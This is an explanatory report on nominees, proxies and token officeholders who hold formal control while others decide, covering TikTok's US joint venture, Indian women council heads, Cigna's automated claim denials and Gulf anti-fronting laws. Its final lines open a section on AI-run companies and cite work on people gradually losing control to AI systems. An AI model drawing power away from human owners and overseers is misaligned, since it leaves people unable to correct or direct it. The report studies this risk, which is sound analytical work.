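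Proxy holders have no money in the company, which might make them careless, but the parent cannot dismiss them just for refusing a request. A security committee inside the company controls and records visits and communications with the parent. The company also reports on its compliance every year and meets officials from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to review it. If the arrangement fails, the agency can suspend the company's clearance. This would put its classified contracts at risk, so the foreign parent could also lose money by interfering.

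This works well for security, because the government wants to keep secrets and does not mind who earns the profit. It would be useless for a law like Nigeria's, which was meant to give local people a share of the profit.

### The TikTok law

The video app TikTok raised a different security problem. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had access to data on American users and ran the algorithm that chose what they saw. In 2023 ByteDance offered a plan called Project Texas, under which, according to Fortune (2026), it would have stored American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. American politicians were not satisfied, and in 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act.

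The Act bans app stores and hosting companies from supporting an app controlled by a "foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An app's company counts as controlled if people or companies based in those countries own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly. It also counts if it is subject to their direction or control, however few shares they hold.

An owner can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", after which the app must no longer be under an adversary's control and its American business may have no operational relationship with former affiliates that remain under such control. The Act specifically rules out cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. Congress apparently recognised that ByteDance could sell its shares and still choose which videos users see. In the airline case, the department had to reach a similar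 conclusion about Virgin's brand licence from the general words "actual control".

The president decides whether a sale qualifies, after consulting government agencies. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement. In September 2025 he signed an order approving a proposed deal. The order's terms included a new American joint venture, a new board and a 20% limit on ByteDance's stake, according to Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*.

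### The joint venture of January 2026

ByteDance signed binding agreements in December with Oracle, an American software company, Silver Lake, an American investment firm, and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, as Fortune (2025) reported. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Outlook Business gives the division of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture:

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
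| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake | 15% |
| MGX | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance's stake is just below the limit, but it is still the largest single shareholder. Accounts of the deal usually say that Americans hold the majority. However, Oracle, Silver Lake and the smaller new investors have at most 35% between them, excluding MGX, which is Emirati. An American majority therefore requires Americans to hold about half of the 30.1% that belongs to affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors. The Act does not require an American majority, and these investors are not necessarily Chinese. But many of them presumably still profit when ByteDance does well, so they may be reluctant to oppose it.

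SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that the venture has a seven-member, majority-American board that includes TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew. Adam Presser, who previously ran operations at TikTok, became the venture's chief executive.

The venture runs only part of TikTok's American business. An internal memo described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) made it responsible for protecting data, securing the algorithm and moderating content. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) says that TikTok's existing American companies kept online shopping, advertising and marketing. ByteDance kept the activities that bring in most of the money and, at least on paper, gave up the ones that worried Congress. Alibaba did nearly the reverse in China, keeping most of the revenue in companies it owned and putting licences in companies it did not own.

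After the talks in September 2025, a Chinese official said the deal included a licence for TikTok's algorithm. The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Trivium China found that the January announcement left it unclear who owned the algorithm.

### Did control move?

The argument that the TikTok joint venture took control away from ByteDance starts with the board. ByteDance cannot outvote the other shareholders, and directors appointed by others could refuse if it wanted the venture to promote or bury certain videos. Under Project Texas, ByteDance would still have owned the company whose board was supposed to restrain it. Fortune considers ownership the main difference between the two plans. This difference is important because owners can replace managers who give in to pressure.

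However, the venture has several of the features that counted against Virgin America. Its chief executive came from the foreign group, ByteDance, which also created the business and supplied its most important technology. The app still depends on a commercial operation that ByteDance runs. The Transportation Department would probably have asked for a new chief executive and for proof that the venture could survive without ByteDance. But Congress wrote a different standard for TikTok, and a former TikTok manager may be the person best able to run the venture.

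The algorithm is the hardest part to reconcile with the Act. If ByteDance handed over a copy that the venture's own engineers retrain and change, the licence might involve little continuing cooperation. But if ByteDance's engineers still supply updates or explain how the system works, that looks very much like the cooperation Congress ruled out. A useful test would be whether the venture could keep the feed working and improving without ByteDance's help.

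In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the TikTok venture's board has formal authority over what Americans see, but it has real authority only if its staff understand the algorithm well enough to notice harmful changes. Oracle can inspect the code, but a recommendation system learns from data, so the code alone may not show why it favours one video over another. Finding out would also require testing what the system recommends.

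The TikTok decision received much less outside scrutiny than the Virgin America decision. Competitors' lawyers read the airline's contracts and filed objections for more than a year. The Department of Transportation published its reasons and conditions, with confidential details blacked out. Trump approved the TikTok framework four months before the deal closed. Officials may have examined the TikTok contracts closely in private, but outsiders have had little information to check.

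Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) criticizes the deal on different grounds. The technology news site, which had never believed that TikTok was much of a danger, says Trump in effect gave a controlling stake to some of his friends, after which the official concerns about the app "magically melted away". On this view, control did move, but to people whose influence over the feed should also worry Americans. The Act does not protect against that because it covers only control from the four adversary countries.

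### The position in late 2026

The Techdirt article responded to a July 2026 Justice Department memo, which concluded that the administration could use TikTok on government devices again. A 2022 law had banned the app from those devices, along with any successor that ByteDance or an entity it owns develops or provides. Techdirt mocked the conclusion as a claim that "owned" no longer means "owned". The department's lawyers have a point about ownership, because few people would say that a company with 19.9% of a business owns it. It is harder to argue that ByteDance no longer develops the app if ByteDance's algorithm is still central to it.

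Congress is still examining TikTok. According to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the American news site of that name, TikTok representatives are due at an open round table of a House select committee on 15 December, where they will have to answer questions about possible Chinese influence on the algorithm and the protection of Americans' data. The venture's security chief, Will Farrell, was supposed to appear at a similar event in August, but the company unexpectedly withdrew.

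## Offices reserved by law: women council heads in India and human reviewers of automated decisions

India reserves local government posts for women on a far larger scale than American law reserves top airline posts for citizens. A 1992 constitutional amendment set aside for women at least a third of village council seats and a third of council head posts. About 1.5 million women now hold elected posts in rural local government, 46.6% of the total, and 21 states have raised the reserved share to half.

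The head of a village council, called a pradhan or sarpanch depending on the state, oversees spending on wells, roads and public buildings and helps decide who receives welfare. Indians call a man who does this job in place of his elected wife a sarpanch pati, or "sarpanch's husband".

### Husbands who act for elected wives

In 2023 a charity asked India's Supreme Court to act against the practice, and the court referred the matter to the government. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj's resulting committee report, *Transforming Women's Representation and Role in Panchayati Raj Institutions* (2025), describes husbands, fathers-in-law and other male relatives who run councils while the elected women serve as figureheads.

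Ms Sabo gave up her say at Quay Storage by signing a proxy, which a court could cancel. A woman who heads a council in India may have signed nothing, so a court may have no document to cancel. Many of these women depend on relatives for money and for transport to meetings, have had little schooling, and come from places where custom discourages women from speaking in front of older men.

Punjab has banned male relatives from attending official meetings on an elected woman's behalf, but they can still decide what she says when she attends herself. According to the committee, relatives responded to the ban by writing out her answers beforehand or messaging her during the meeting.

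She also remains legally responsible. The committee found "plenty of evidence" of elected women in jail over mismanaged funds and other corruption. It did not say how many had followed a relative's instructions, but a woman who signs whatever her husband gives her runs a similar risk to the Thai nominees convicted in the China Railway case.

For *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (2026), Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood had callers phone council heads in Rajasthan in 2024 to see who deals with the public. The callers used the numbers the heads had given in their election papers. Of 377 answered calls to seats reserved for women, 35 (9%) reached the elected woman, while male relatives answered 319. When the callers asked to speak to her, whoever had answered usually refused. In seats open to both sexes, 76% of answered calls reached the head.

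That comparison mixes the effect of the quota with the effect of being a woman, because men hold most open seats. The sample included 42 women in open seats, and of the 32 calls to them that were answered, only five reached the woman herself. Women in rural India are also less likely than men to own a phone, although candidates had sworn that these numbers were theirs. A man who answers his wife's phone and won't pass it to her clearly controls access to her, but the call can't show who makes council decisions, such as where to put a hand pump.

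Rajasthan is probably worse than average. A study of 16 states for the ministry found the practice most common in the Hindi-speaking north and centre, less common in the south and north-east, and almost absent in Kerala. It credited much of this to women's self-help groups, where members gain experience of leading before they stand for election. Even within Rajasthan, 32% of answered calls to reserved seats in Jaipur city reached the elected woman.

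### Wells and roads in two districts

The way India chooses which council headships to reserve for women lets researchers measure what the women do in office. In West Bengal, officials listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved every third headship, starting with the first. The selection did not depend on whether a council already had better wells or more powerful women, so any later difference between reserved and unreserved councils is likely to come from the reservation.

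Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, used this to study 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 villages in Udaipur, a much poorer district of Rajasthan. In each village, their team drew a map with a group of residents and asked which wells, roads and other works had been built or repaired since the last election (in Udaipur, over the previous two years). The team therefore did not have to rely on the head's account. They also recorded what men and women had formally asked the council for in the previous six months.

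| | Birbhum, reserved | Birbhum, unreserved | Udaipur, reserved | Udaipur, unreserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired per village | 23.8 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% | 90% | 98% |

In both districts, drinking water made up a larger share of women's requests for public works than of men's (31% against 17% in Birbhum, and 54% against 43% in Udaipur). Roads made up a larger share of women's requests in Birbhum, where women did much of the paid road work, but a larger share of men's in Udaipur, because men travelled further to find jobs.

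Roads were better under women heads in Birbhum and worse under them in Udaipur, as expected from the requests in each place. If women had simply worked harder than men, or if villagers had overstated what women achieved, roads should have looked better in both places. The pattern did not hold for irrigation in Birbhum, where men asked for it five times as often as women did, but reserved councils built about as much of it as the others.

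The women heads were also poorer and less experienced than the men. Chattopadhyay and Duflo checked whether these differences explained the results by comparing the women with men who were new to the post, with heads whose seats would be reserved at the next election, and with heads elected under separate quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. The gap in drinking water stayed between 8 and 11 facilities per village, though these smaller comparisons are less precise.

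Women heads responded no more than men to the particular complaints of each village, and seem to have spent money on their own priorities, which other women often shared. Yet 43% of those in Birbhum said their husbands helped them with the job, while 13% of heads in unreserved seats had help from a spouse. Only 28% of these women had taken part in council activities before the election, compared with 78% of heads in unreserved seats.

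### Larger samples, smaller effects

Later research has been less encouraging. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*, Green, Singh and Sood examined 4,351 councils in Rajasthan, using records from a national programme that guarantees villagers paid work on local projects. Councils with no reservation in 2005 or 2010 completed about 52 projects each between 2011 and 2014. Reserving the headship for women in 2010 changed the number by less than one project, and the estimate is precise enough that a rise of more than about 5% is unlikely.

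The type of project did not change much either. Unreserved councils had an average of 5.8 water-conservation projects, and a reservation in 2010 added 0.05. Green and colleagues also found little effect in more than 21,000 councils in Uttar Pradesh. Chattopadhyay and Duflo, however, had found 56% more drinking-water facilities in reserved councils in Udaipur.

The two studies counted slightly different things. Green and colleagues looked at the jobs programme, which must spend most of its money on wages and so suits digging ponds better than buying pumps. Chattopadhyay and Duflo counted every drinking-water facility, whoever had paid for it. But Green and colleagues also looked at schools, health centres and piped water, and found almost no effect there either. The Udaipur result now looks like a poor guide to Rajasthan as a whole. The Birbhum result is harder to dismiss because the new study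 did not cover West Bengal.

Other studies are also divided. According to Green and colleagues' review, *Tokenism or Agency?* (Ban and Rao, 2008) found no effect on infrastructure, even for drinking water, in 106 councils in southern India. The review also describes a survey of 242 villages in 16 states, where women spent less time fetching water after a reservation. *Can Political Reservation Improve Female Empowerment?*, which uses national data from three council terms, finds little effect on how villagers rated public services but a lasting rise in political participation.

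Reserving council headships for women has done little to help them win those posts once the reservation ends. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood followed over 25,000 councils through four elections. In Rajasthan, an earlier reservation either had no effect on women's chances of winning a headship once it was open again or slightly reduced them. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised their chances by one to four percentage points, from a base of 15% to 19%. An earlier study of Mumbai found a rise of about 18 points. Villagers who have always dealt with a council head's husband have learned little about whether she can govern.

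### Why proxies and real effects can coexist

Chattopadhyay and Duflo's model of council spending helps to explain how many women can be figureheads while reserved councils still spend differently on average. The council's policy is a compromise between what the head wants and what powerful local people want:

policy = α × (head's preference) + (1 − α) × (local elite's preference).

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, measures the head's influence. Suppose council spending is also scored from 0 (everything on water) to 1 (everything on roads). The elite wants 0.8, a typical male head wants 0.7 and a typical female head wants 0.2. If α is 0.5, the man's council ends up at 0.75 and the woman's at 0.50.

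The model first gives every head the same influence, but this assumption is easy to relax. If a husband takes over and his wife's influence falls to 0.1, her council is at 0.74, almost the same as the man's. If this happens in 60 of 100 reserved councils, their average is about 0.64, so spending still moves 11 points towards water, even though most of the women decide very little. If it happens in 90, the average is about 0.72 and the shift is only 3 points, which a study could easily miss.

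Proxies may have been less common in Birbhum around 2000 than they are in Rajasthan now, which could reconcile much of the evidence. Green and colleagues suggest that men may have become better over time at putting female relatives into reserved posts. More encouragingly, they also suggest that male heads may have moved closer to women's priorities because a woman could hold the post next. Nobody seems to have measured proxies and spending in the same councils over time, which would help distinguish these explanations.

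It also mattered which post the law reserved. West Bengal reserved a third of ordinary council seats in 1993, but women became heads of only 196 of its 3,324 councils. The head is the only full-time member and, in practice, holds the real power, despite having no veto. The state reserved headships as well in 1998, and the Birbhum results come from the two years after that. Councils had also recently gained much more freedom over their spending, so the head had spending decisions to make.

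A council head also needs access to the council's documents. For *Who Actually Governs?*, Heinze, Brulé and Chauchard surveyed 320 councils in Maharashtra and watched the head, the deputy and the council secretary discuss a decision together. Heads from reserved seats scored 10 to 27 percentage points lower than other heads on eight measures of how much they took part and how much others thought they mattered. Male politicians and officials sometimes refused to give these women the budget, new policy circulars or the council's chequebook. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the women had formal authority but lacked the information they needed for real authority.

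Husbands are only part of the problem. Boston University's *Institutional Practices, Not Power-Hungry Husbands, Are the Biggest Problem Facing Female Leaders* reports that the same researchers argue that the way local government works lets inequality persist after women take office. Most council secretaries in the Maharashtra survey thought higher officials would be unlikely to punish anyone who took over the head's work. Rotation makes matters worse because a headship is usually reserved for one five-year term, so the woman often has to leave just as she has learned the job.

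Chauchard, Brulé and Heinze (2025), in *Inclusive reforms as levers for social exclusion*, go further and blame the male politicians who wrote the reform, arguing that they wanted credit for a spectacular number of women in office but left out the safeguards that would have given the women power. They admit that intentional sabotage is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove, and carelessness could have produced the same law.

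Some women do take charge. Sunita Gagrai, a council head in Jharkhand, spent over two years helping villagers claim benefits before she stood for election. A former council head from another district then taught her the rules. She held public meetings twice a week, which approved about 120 pensions and 64 homes. The ministry's committee chose her as a success story, so she is hardly typical, but her case suggests that having an adviser who doesn't want the office helps.

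The committee recommended "exemplary penalties" for relatives who take over, rewards for people who report them, helplines, and software that answers legal questions in local languages. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj (2025) told parliament in March that the government had accepted the recommendations, but much depends on the states, which run the councils. Penalties may be the weakest of these ideas, because the best witness against a husband is usually his wife, who has to go on living with him. Training and direct access to the accounts would help her without requiring her to accuse anyone.

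### Cigna's doctors

Some laws reserve a decision, instead of a post, for a qualified person. Many American states expect a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PXDX to compare each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch of claims without opening the patients' files.

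Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were legally free to disagree with the system, but they couldn't have read a medical record in that time.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Some of this is reasonable. A doctor adds little when a claim merely has the wrong code, and an insurer that studied every cheap test in depth would have higher costs. But patients still faced the bill for treatment they had already received, and a law that requires a doctor's judgement does not protect them if the doctor only signs.

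Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. California then passed a law, in force since January 2025, under which only a doctor or other qualified health professional, not software, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, addresses the problem at Cigna more directly. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

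### Uber's reviewers and SCHUFA's scores

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can avoid this rule by having a person take part in the decision, so it has a reason to appoint a reviewer who does very little, much as a foreign investor facing an ownership cap has a reason to find a nominee.

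Uber, the ride-hailing company, said that its staff had reviewed the cases of several drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown the human review to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers. The burden of proof was on Uber, which made sense because the drivers could not see what happened inside the company.

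In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's view, the woman could have been left unable to find out how her score was calculated, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

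This resembles the Philippine look-through rule, except that the court traced a decision instead of shares. It looked past the lender, which had the formal right to decide, to the company whose calculation usually determined the outcome. The court would presumably have ruled differently if the lender had often approved people with poor scores or refused people with good ones.

### What makes a reviewer's part meaningful

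Under European regulators' guidance on the "solely automated" rule, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the Uber ruling, a company must also be able to show this. The Cigna case shows that time matters too, because even a well-trained doctor with full authority and access to every file can't review a claim in about a second.

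Newer laws include some of these tests. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also lets organisations make more solely automated decisions than before, if they tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. This may reduce the number of token reviewers, because a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it.

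The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further for companies like Uber. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the automated systems must be able to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job. Most nominees have no such protection, and neither does a woman council head whose family can make her life miserable if she disagrees.

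Even a qualified reviewer with enough time may trust the machine too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%.

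A company's record of how often its reviewers overrule the software is useful evidence, but it doesn't show what share of the software's mistakes they catch. If a system makes mistakes in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch a fifth of them, they will overrule it in 1% of cases. Reviewers who catch every mistake made by a system that errs in 1% of cases will have the same record. To tell the two groups apart, an inspector could slip in some cases with known errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewers catch.

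## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the laws described so far uses a test that officials can easily check, such as who holds the shares, the votes or a post, on the assumption that the power to decide goes with them. In the cases below, that assumption was wrong or disputed.

| Case | What the law counted | Who met the count | Where decisions were made | What bound the formal holder | How the gap came to light | What the state did |
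|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's licence holders | Shares | Four Chinese insiders | Alibaba's management and board | Loans, pledges, proxies, a place in the group | Alibaba's own filings | Tolerated them; tightened rules for younger companies |
| Chinachem's bank shares | Shares | A mainland firm | Chinachem | Loan and nominee agreements | The nominee claimed the shares | Voided the agreements, ordered compensation |
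| Emirati 51% companies | Shares | Emirati nominees | Foreign investors | Fees and side agreements | Widely known | Tolerated them, then dropped the cap |
| Shin Corporation | Shares and capital | Kularb Kaew's Thai investors | Temasek | Few votes, reportedly guaranteed loans | Scrutiny of a prime minister's family | Found a breach; police never acted |
| China Railway No. 10 (Thailand) | Shares and capital | Three Thais | The Chinese side | Unclear | A tower collapsed | Convicted the company, its director and the nominees |
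| McArthur Mining | Shares | Olympic, through Madridejos | Disputed | Dependence on MBMI's money | A rival's challenge | Ruled the company foreign |
| Nigerian joint ventures | Shares | Nigerian investors | Foreign managers, by their own account | Nothing, but small stakes and foreign know-how | Academic research | Loosened the quotas, then repealed them |
| Swifambo | Black ownership | Swifambo | Vossloh | Payment and a supply agreement | PRASA's new board sued | Cancelled the contract |
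| Virgin America, 2006 | Votes, posts, actual control | American officers; the funds fell short | Largely Virgin Group | Loans, vetoes, brand licence | Licence review | Demanded changes, then approved |
| TikTok's joint venture | Foreign-adversary shares and control | New investors, with ByteDance at 19.9% | Unclear for the algorithm | ByteDance's technology | Public debate before the sale | Approved the sale |
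| Indian council heads | Women in the post | Elected women | Often male relatives | Family, money, lack of documents | Plain to villagers; phone survey | Promised training and penalties |
| Cigna's claim reviews | A doctor's decision | Company doctors | Largely the software | About a second per claim | Journalists | Some states tightened their laws |

Only Virgin America's arrangements came to light through a routine official check, and its competitors did much of the investigating. Most of the others came to light because of an event that regulators did not initiate, such as a quarrel, a change of management or the collapse of a building.

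### Four routes around the count

The formal holders in these cases lacked control for one of four reasons, though some cases combine them:

- A registered owner follows another person's instructions under a private agreement, as Emirati nominees did.
- An outsider controls the company by contract without owning its shares, as Alibaba does with its licence holders and Vossloh did with Swifambo.
- The owners are genuine, but too scattered or passive to steer the company, as in many Nigerian joint ventures.
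- An officeholder lacks the time, information or standing to refuse, like Cigna's doctors and many women who head Indian councils.

Nominee shareholding differs little from contractual control, since Alibaba's registered shareholders signed much the same documents as Ms Sabo did at Quay Storage. The practical difference is that Alibaba publicly describes its contracts in the annual report it files with the US markets regulator. It also sent that report to investors in Hong Kong through its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026).

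A nominee in Thailand is useful only while officials believe the nominee is a real investor, so the agreement has to stay hidden. The other three routes don't need secrecy. The Lagos soap factory's share register was correct, some PRASA officials knew that Swifambo was a front, and villagers usually know when a husband runs the council in his wife's place. Even nominees need secrecy only where officials act on what they learn, and in the Emirates officials mostly did not. According to Mondaq, company law there also allowed shareholders to split profits in a different ratio from their shares, so part of the typical side agreement was legal.

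A register of beneficial owners can therefore expose Sabo, but the authorities would learn nothing new from it about the soap factory or the council. Disclosure can still prompt a change in the law, as the reporting on Cigna probably did, and it gives officials who test for actual control information they can use. But someone must have the power to act on that information, and a law that counts only shares or posts gives officials no grounds to act.

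### Why formal holders obeyed, and when they stopped

An annual fee is the simplest way to keep a nominee loyal, but it becomes less effective as the company grows. Suppose a nominee earns 50,000 a year for holding 51% of a company worth 1 million. The shares are worth 510,000, or about ten years of fees. If the company grows to 10 million, the shares are worth 102 years of fees, and the nominee may be tempted to sue for them.

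Debt can remove a nominee's temptation to sell the shares, because a nominee who owes their full value gains nothing from the sale. This works only if a court enforces the debt in full. Chinachem's nominee gained nearly $400 million by breaking its agreement, even after subtracting the compensation that the court ordered.

Relying on family ties to control a nominee costs nothing and leaves no document for a court to cancel. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by FATF, the standard-setter, and the Egmont Group, an international network of financial intelligence units, identifies informal nominees, such as spouses, children and business associates, as a key weakness. Family ties can also break suddenly, as when the former wife of Tudou's founder sued for part of his stake.

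Both sides show restraint as long as they expect the relationship to last, but removing the Emirati cap ended many such relationships. Horizlaw's *A Subtle Shift in the Court's Approach Towards Nominee Arrangements* says that investors' requests for their shares disrupted partnerships that sometimes went back generations. A nominee who handed over the shares could expect no more fees, which helps to explain why some nationals then claimed that they had been real shareholders all along.

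Fear of prosecution can also keep nominees quiet, because complaining to the authorities means confessing to their own part in the arrangement. The hidden owner has the same fear and so cannot easily sue a disloyal nominee. Once an investigation is under way, however, confessing may shorten a nominee's sentence, as it did for China Railway's Thai shareholders.

Officeholders have much less to gain from breaking away than nominee shareholders do. A nominee who stops cooperating may end up with a bank stake or a games company, while a doctor who insists on reading every file only works more slowly and perhaps displeases an employer. Arrangements that rely on a powerless officeholder may therefore last longer, even without a contract, than those that rely on a nominee.

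### Dropping the cap in the Emirates, prosecuting in Saudi Arabia

The Emirates passed a law against fronting in 2004, with a fine of up to 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000) for a first offence. According to Clyde & Co's *UAE Government repeals Anti-Fronting Law* (2024), the government put off implementing the law year after year, and the law firm knew of no active prosecution. The government repealed the law with effect from October 2024.

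By then the UAE had removed the main reason for fronting. The general 51% local ownership requirement ended on 1 June 2021, according to Gibson Dunn's *100% Foreign Ownership Permitted in the UAE* (2021). Sovereign Group's *UAE opens up to 100% foreign ownership of companies* explains that the UAE also stopped requiring joint-stock companies to have an Emirati chairman and a majority of Emirati directors at the same time. Strategic sectors still require approval, according to the UAE Government's *Full foreign ownership of commercial companies* (2026).

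Under the old rule, a foreign investor who used a paid nominee paid an Emirati but still ran the business. Ending the rule cost these nominees income, but the country probably lost little control because the nominees had never given it much.

Many of the old arrangements remain after the reform, especially in sectors that still have ownership limits, according to Clyde & Co. Horizlaw reports that when an investor proved in court that the local shareholder was a nominee, judges traditionally declared the company void. The investor, as the real owner, received the liquidation proceeds but could lose the business. In September 2024 Dubai's Court of Cassation overturned a judgment that had ordered such a liquidation and sent the case back to the appeal court.

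Saudi Arabia's stricter *Anti-Concealment Law* (2020) covers anyone who lets a non-Saudi use their licence or name to run a business the non-Saudi is not licensed to run. Both parties face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), over 40 times Thailand's maximum fine. The contracts between them are void, and a convicted foreigner faces deportation.

The law also gives each party a reason to inform on the other. A court may spare an offender prison and the fine if the offender informs the authorities before they discover the offence, and the information leads to arrests or seizures. This exemption helps the foreigner less, because it does not mention deportation. Shabrawi (2026), in *7 شروط تعفي المتورط في جريمة التستر من العقوبات*, reports that lawyers count seven conditions for the exemption, which may deter a nominee who isn't sure of meeting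 them all.

Secret agreements are hard to prove, so Saudi law also penalises some of the tools used to carry them out. A company commits a lesser violation if it unlawfully gives a non-Saudi the means to exercise "unrestricted authority" over it, or runs its business through someone else's bank account. A committee can fine it up to 500,000 riyals or close it for up to 90 days. An irrevocable proxy like Sabo's might well count as such a means, and officials would not need to prove why she signed it.

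The Saudi government gave offenders about a year to come forward before it enforced the law in full. Saudi Gazette's *Deadline to correct tasattur violations extended for another six months* (2021) lists six ways to correct a violation, including making the foreigner a partner or registering the business in the foreigner's own name. Saudi Arabia used some of the Emirati remedy, but only for people who admitted their violations.

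Saudi inspectors made 35,280 visits in 2025 and found 1,017 suspected cases, or about 3%, according to Saudi Gazette's *Over 1,000 suspected commercial cover up cases detected in 2025* (2026). They referred 724 violations to the committee and only 47 to prosecutors. Fines totalled 8.69 million riyals, an average of about 12,000 riyals ($3,200) per violation referred to the committee. An informant who took no part in the offence can receive up to 30% of the fine, which in an average case would be at most 3,600 riyals, a modest reward for reporting an employer.

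These figures are weak evidence of whether concealment is falling. Argaam's *Commerce Ministry reports 2,734 concealment violations in Q4 2024* (2025) gives nearly four times as many referrals to the committee in one quarter as in the whole of 2025. It also lists labour, tax and electronic-payment breaches among the main violations, so many of the businesses may not have had a nominee. The number of inspections varied just as much. Saudi Gazette reported over 286,000 tours in 2024, though officials may have counted these differently. In November 2026 inspectors found 137 suspected cases in 3,744 visits, according to Akhbaar24's *ضبط 137 حالة اشتباه بالتستر التجاري خلال نوفمبر* (2026).

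The official signs of concealment include unregistered workers, an unused company bank account and no means of electronic payment, according to Saudi Gazette. These signs are useful for detecting it in small shops that deal in cash, but a foreign group with good accountants would show none of them.

### What each response can reach

Tolerating evasion takes a government little effort and lets foreign money in, but it leaves the formal holders and hidden owners to settle disputes under contracts that a court may not enforce. Prosecution works best against nominee arrangements, in which someone has lied or signed an illegal agreement. It can do little about 6,000 genuine shareholders who don't vote, because none of them has broken the law.

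A test of actual control can cover contracts, loans and vetoes as well. It worked reasonably well on Virgin America, but that review was slow and relied on rivals eager to find fault with the airline. Thailand has so many companies with foreign shareholders that it could apply such a test in full only to the largest or most sensitive. The Saudi ban on granting unrestricted authority is a version that takes fewer resources, and officials can apply it to businesses as small as a corner shop.

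Dropping the ownership cap removes the reason for using nominees, which suits a government that no longer needs the cap for its original purpose. It does not help if the government still wants local people to make the decisions. Larger individual stakes, access to the accounts, enough time and protection from dismissal are more useful remedies when owners are passive or officeholders lack power.

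### What the known cases leave out

The cases can show how evasion works but not how common it is, because nearly all of them became known when an arrangement failed, someone exposed it or the law required disclosure. A nominee who collects a fee for 30 years and then quietly transfers the shares leaves no court record.

The study by FATF and the Egmont Group has the same limitation. It examined 106 cases in which people had hidden their ownership of assets, mostly the proceeds of crime, and found nominees in "a large majority" of them. This shows how common nominees are in schemes that investigators chose to write up, not how many companies with nominees are hiding something or how often foreigners evade ownership caps. The study notes that appointing nominees is lawful in most countries, and mentions evading such caps as one use of them.

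Nominees can be much more common in the cases investigators uncover than among all companies that hide their owners. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 companies in a country hide their real owners, half of them with nominees and half in other ways, while another 9,500 use nominees for innocent reasons. If investigators uncover one in ten of the nominee schemes and one in fifty of the others, they will find 50 nominee cases and ten others. Nominees would then appear in 83% of the known cases but only half of all the schemes, and only 5% of the companies with nominees would be hiding their owners.

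The study offers evidence that many schemes go unreported. Lawyers, accountants or other professionals took part in most of the cases, but only four of them recognised something suspicious and reported it. About half were complicit, and the rest could have noticed but did not.

Saudi inspections can't be used to estimate the rate of evasion either. According to the Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *National Anti-Commercial Concealment Program Carries Out 4,242 Inspection Visits During November* (2025), inspectors choose businesses that already show signs of concealment. The share of suspected cases among all Saudi businesses could be much lower than 3%, or higher if better-organised schemes don't show those signs.

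Selection bias also distorts the comparison between the four routes. Nominee arrangements leave records because they end in lawsuits and confessions. Passive shareholders rarely sue, so the evidence on Nigeria depends heavily on what managers said about themselves. Control through genuine but passive owners may therefore be much more common than the number of known cases suggests.

The more reliable figures come from researchers who started with a full list rather than with a case that had become a scandal. These figures include the estimate of how many US-listed Chinese companies use a VIE and the results of the phone survey in Rajasthan.

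## Human owners and directors of companies run by AI

Most of the arrangements described so far served someone who wanted power or profit that the law reserved for others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone setting out to take it.

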